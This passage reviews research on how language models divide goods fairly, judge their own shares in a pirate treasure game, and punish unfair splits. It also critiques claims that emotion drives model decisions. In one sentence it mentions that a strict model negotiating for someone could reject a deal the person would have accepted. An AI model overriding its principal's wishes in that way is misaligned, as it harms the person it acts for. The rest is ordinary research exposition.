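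## Dividing goods and punishing unfair shares

Questions of fairness also arise when group membership is irrelevant, as when heirs divide an estate. Economists and computer scientists have exact definitions of a fair division, so a program can check which definitions an answer satisfies. Researchers still have to decide which one matters, because the definitions conflict.

### Three rules for Ann and Ben

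Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide a bicycle, a lamp and a radio between them. Ann values them at 6, 3 and 1, and Ben values them at 5, 1 and 4. They can't split an item, but they can throw items away.

A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. If vᵢ(Aⱼ) is the value that person i puts on person j's share, this means that for every i and j

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ)

Another rule is to make shares as equal in value as possible by minimizing the gap between the largest and smallest vᵢ(Aᵢ). A third is to maximize total value, the sum of all the vᵢ(Aᵢ).

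| Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Total | Who feels envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Lamp and radio | 6 | 5 | 11 | Nobody |
| Bicycle and lamp | Radio | 9 | 4 | 13 | Ben |
| Radio | Lamp | 1 | 1 | 2 | Both |

The greatest total is 13, but Ben would value Ann's share at 6 and his own at only 4. To make the shares exactly equal, Ann and Ben would have to throw away the bicycle, and each would still prefer the other's share.

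Equality seems like a poor rule here, but envy-freeness has drawbacks too. If the only item were a painting that both people wanted, avoiding envy would require throwing it away. No single rule is the fair one, so researchers can test which rule a language model follows, but cannot treat any of them as the correct answer.

### How language models divide goods

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 ten division problems that Herreiner and Puppe had put to people in 2007. They asked each model 100 times per problem for the division it considered fairest, and told it that there were no correct or incorrect answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that satisfied each rule. An answer can satisfy more than one.

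| | Equal by value | Envy-free | Greatest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 36.2 |

People chose equal shares about four times as often as the models did. The columns are not directly comparable, because most problems have several envy-free divisions but only one equal division.

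In one problem, the most popular answer among people, chosen by 32.6%, gave each of three recipients a share they valued at 45. Another division would have given them shares they valued at 48, 60 and 52, leaving all three better off and none envious. Only 28.1% of people chose it, but it was the most frequent answer from both GPT-4o and Claude. GPT-4o proposed the equal division once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. Hosseini and Khanna describe such differences as a lack of alignment with human preferences, but in this case the models' answer is easier to defend.

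The models' answers are harder to defend in a problem with three items and 5 units of money. If each person gets a suitable item, the shares are worth 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person makes them all equal without wasting anything. Of the people, 55.1% did this, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none from the other two models. Giving the money to the third person was also defensible, because that person valued the first person's item at 50 and would otherwise have envied it, but only 12.7% of people and 4% of Gemini's answers chose that.

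The models may have failed to find equal divisions rather than rejected equality. Their explanations show that they tended to hand out items one by one to whoever valued them highly, which rarely leads to equal shares. With four items and three people, a model has to search through 256 possible divisions to find the equal one, if any item can be thrown away. When Hosseini and Khanna told GPT-4o to make the shares equal, it succeeded in only 3% to 37% of attempts, depending on the problem, and the other models never exceeded 12%. But when Claude was told to find the division with the greatest total value, it did so in at least 85% of attempts.

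The researchers then gave the models lists of four or five divisions to choose from, mostly the ones people had chosen most often, so the models didn't have to search for one. GPT-4o and Claude picked equal shares more than 80% of the time in the problem where GPT-4o had proposed them once in 100 attempts and Claude never had. Gemini and Llama still picked equal shares in less than 2% of cases across all the lists, so their difference from people seems to be one of preference.

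The word "fair" also affected the answers. When the researchers asked for the "most desirable" division, or just "an allocation", all four models shifted towards maximizing total value. They evidently associated fairness with something other than total value, even if they could not reliably produce a fair division.

### Judging your own share

Asking a model to judge a finished division also avoids the search problem. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. The prompt stated what each item was worth to the model and which items it received. Some versions also showed the other pirates' shares. The researchers then asked the model either whether its share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap with another pirate. They counted "acceptable" and "no swap" as judging the share fair.

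Each model answered the same 1,500 questions in the same order as 150 people had in an earlier study. The seven models in the main comparison ranged from Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, to GPT-5.6-Terra.

The study adds the rule of proportionality, which says that each of n people should get at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(all items) / n

Among four pirates, a division is proportional if each values their own share at a quarter or more of the total. An envy-free division of all the items is always proportional, because a share that you value at least as much as each of the others must be worth at least the average to you. A proportional division can still cause envy, since you may value your own share at a quarter of the total and someone else's at half.

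The researchers also tested weaker rules for cases where no division meets the strict ones. A share can be one item short of a quarter, or the envy can be small enough to disappear if one item is removed from the envied share. In one example, the treasure is worth $241 to the respondent, whose share is worth $58, about two dollars less than a quarter. The table shows how often respondents judged different kinds of share fair, in per cent:

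| | Envy-free | At least a quarter | One item short of a quarter | Envy that removing one item would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 66.3 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 81.7 | 58.3 | 42.0 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 97.1 | 64.0 | 21.3 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.3 | 48.0 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100.0 | 47.3 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

Han and colleagues conclude that models apply stricter standards than people, but part of the pattern may reflect self-interest rather than fairness. A pirate can think a share fair and still want a better one. A purely selfish pirate would swap whenever another share was worth more, so in the swap questions it would appear to accept every envy-free share and reject all the others. The researchers' analysis of three models' written reasoning supports this. When the question was about swapping and the division wasn't envy-free, 65% to 97% of responses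 focused mainly on the model's own gain.

Answers to the acceptability question are better evidence of a strict standard. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see only its own share, it accepted every share worth at least a quarter, but at most 2% of those just below a quarter. People accepted an estimated 87% to 88% of these. Gemini applied a recognisable principle of fairness more exactly than people did.

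Exact fairness is often impossible when items cannot be divided. Han and colleagues point out that a strict model negotiating for someone could reject a deal that the person would gladly have accepted.

### Swaps that help or hurt others

In one version, the models also knew what the shares were worth to the other pirates, so the researchers could see whose interests a swap served. These are the percentages of opportunities that each respondent took:

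| | Helps only the respondent | Leaves neither worse off | Helps only the other pirate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.7 | 47.5 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 99.5 | 85.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the models were more self-interested than people. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception. It made selfish swaps half as often as people did, but it never gave anything up for another pirate.

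Han and colleagues see the people's selfless swaps as consistent with concern for others. Some may have been mistakes, since the same people turned down more than half of the swaps that would have left neither side worse off. The models were playing pirates with treasure they had no use for, so their choices are weak evidence of how they would treat people whose interests were really at stake.

### Training on people's answers

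Han and colleagues then fine-tuned Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B on 1,190 of the human answers to test whether this would bring the models' judgments closer to people's. Phi-4 agreed with people more often on the acceptability questions that showed every share, but only because it now answered "yes" to all of them. That matched most people's answers, but the model no longer distinguished fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%.

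The researchers attribute the fine-tuning result to the small amount of human data and don't conclude that fine-tuning can never work. The result also gives reason for caution about using agreement as a measure of understanding. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4 matched individual people's answers 67% of the time, more often than any other model in the main comparison, including GPT-5.6-Terra at 61%. Agreement was highest for very large or very small shares, where people also agreed with one another.

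### Paying to punish an unfair split

The pirates had their own shares to think about, but economists also study how people respond when someone else is treated unfairly. In a third-party punishment game, one player divides 30 points with another, who has to accept the split. An observer with 10 points of their own can give up some of them to take away everything the divider kept. Punishing brings the observer no material benefit, so it suggests that they care about the fairness norm.

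In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 1,017 people in this game with GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model 1,017 times, each time with a description of one participant, including age, gender and psychological test scores. The splits ranged from 15:15 to 20:10, and punishing meant giving up between 0 and 9 points. All four models are now old. The GPT-3.5 version dates from January 2024 and the others from the first half of 2025.

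People punished more often as the split became less equal and less often as the cost of punishing rose. The models mostly distinguished only between equal and unequal splits. They rarely punished an equal split, but they punished often at 16:14 and at every split from there to 20:10. A model would therefore often pay to take all 16 points from someone who had kept one point more than half.

Cost also reduced punishment less in the models than in people. On the researchers' measure of this effect, people scored 0.29, o3-mini 0.23, DeepSeek-R1 0.18 and DeepSeek-V3 0.09. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were thus closer to people, but the study tested only four models, and they differ in more than their ability to reason.

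The models ignored how many points they would lose by punishing, but this is weak evidence about their concept of fairness because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the models had no real stakes in the game. They also treated a 16:14 split like a 20:10 split, which is more relevant because judging fairness usually includes judging how serious a wrong is. But the game allowed only full punishment or none, and punishing every unequal split is a coherent rule, if a harsh one.

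### Was it emotion?

Liu and colleagues claim to provide the first causal evidence that emotion guides language models' moral decisions. They asked people and models to rate how positive or negative they felt, and how intensely, on scales from −100 to 100. More negative ratings went with more punishment, and the correlation was much stronger for o3-mini (−0.73) and DeepSeek-R1 (−0.62) than for people (−0.19). Asking for the ratings also increased punishment, by more in three of the models than in people and by about the same amount in o3-mini as in people.

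The researchers measured a pair of numbers in the models' output. A model's next answer depends on the text so far, so a model that has just rated a split −80 might punish more only because it has already called the split bad, without any internal state resembling anger. The descriptions could also have contributed, because they included scores for emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice.

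The researchers had some people solve arithmetic problems on the same kind of grid instead of rating their feelings, and this didn't increase punishment. They report this control only for people, and running it on models would still not separate the effect of emotion from that of evaluating the split. A better control would be to ask a model how unfair the split was, without mentioning feelings. If that increased punishment just as much, emotion would not be needed to explain the effect. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for emotion-related activity in the models' activations, which could provide more direct evidence.

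### When only the wording changes

These differences between models and people don't prove that a model lacks a concept of fairness. People also differ among themselves. In the problem with the three shares of 45, fewer than a third of them agreed on any one answer. Someone who always insists on a full quarter of the treasure disagrees with most people but clearly has a principle.

Changing a verdict counts more heavily against a model when only the wording has changed, as sometimes happened with Delphi, because the facts give no reason for a different verdict. Hosseini and Khanna found many such changes. They normally let a model answer freely and then asked it to put its answer into a fixed format. When they asked for that format from the start, the most frequent answer changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o, five for Llama, six for Gemini and seven for Claude. In one problem with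 the fixed format, Gemini chose the same division 99 times out of 100, but only 7 times after the researchers changed the order in which they listed the items, which has no bearing on who should get what.

Some of these reversals could again be failures of search, if a new order led the model to hand out the items differently. Judging a finished share is a better test because the model doesn't have to divide the items itself, and the results are mixed. When the story changed from pirates to refugees sharing disaster supplies, Phi-4 went from accepting 100% of shares of at least a quarter to accepting 27%. That change may be defensible, since need matters more in a disaster. It is harder to explain why Gemma accepted 12% of such shares when the pirates had found treasure but 37% when they had won prizes. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted at least 98% in every setting.

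People are not fully consistent either. Both people and models are less likely to approve of a share when asked whether it is "fair" instead of "acceptable", though the wording affects the most advanced models less. The two words differ slightly in meaning, so some change may be reasonable. Switching the question from acceptability to swapping changes the decision itself. With that switch, people's approval fell from 73% to 31%, while GPT-5.6-Terra's fell only from 30% to 26%.

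Consistency alone is not enough, because the fine-tuned Phi-4 would pass any rewording test on the acceptability questions by always answering "yes". As in the story of the baking judge and her landlord, a test should also include changes that ought to alter the verdict, such as moving the most valuable item to another pirate.
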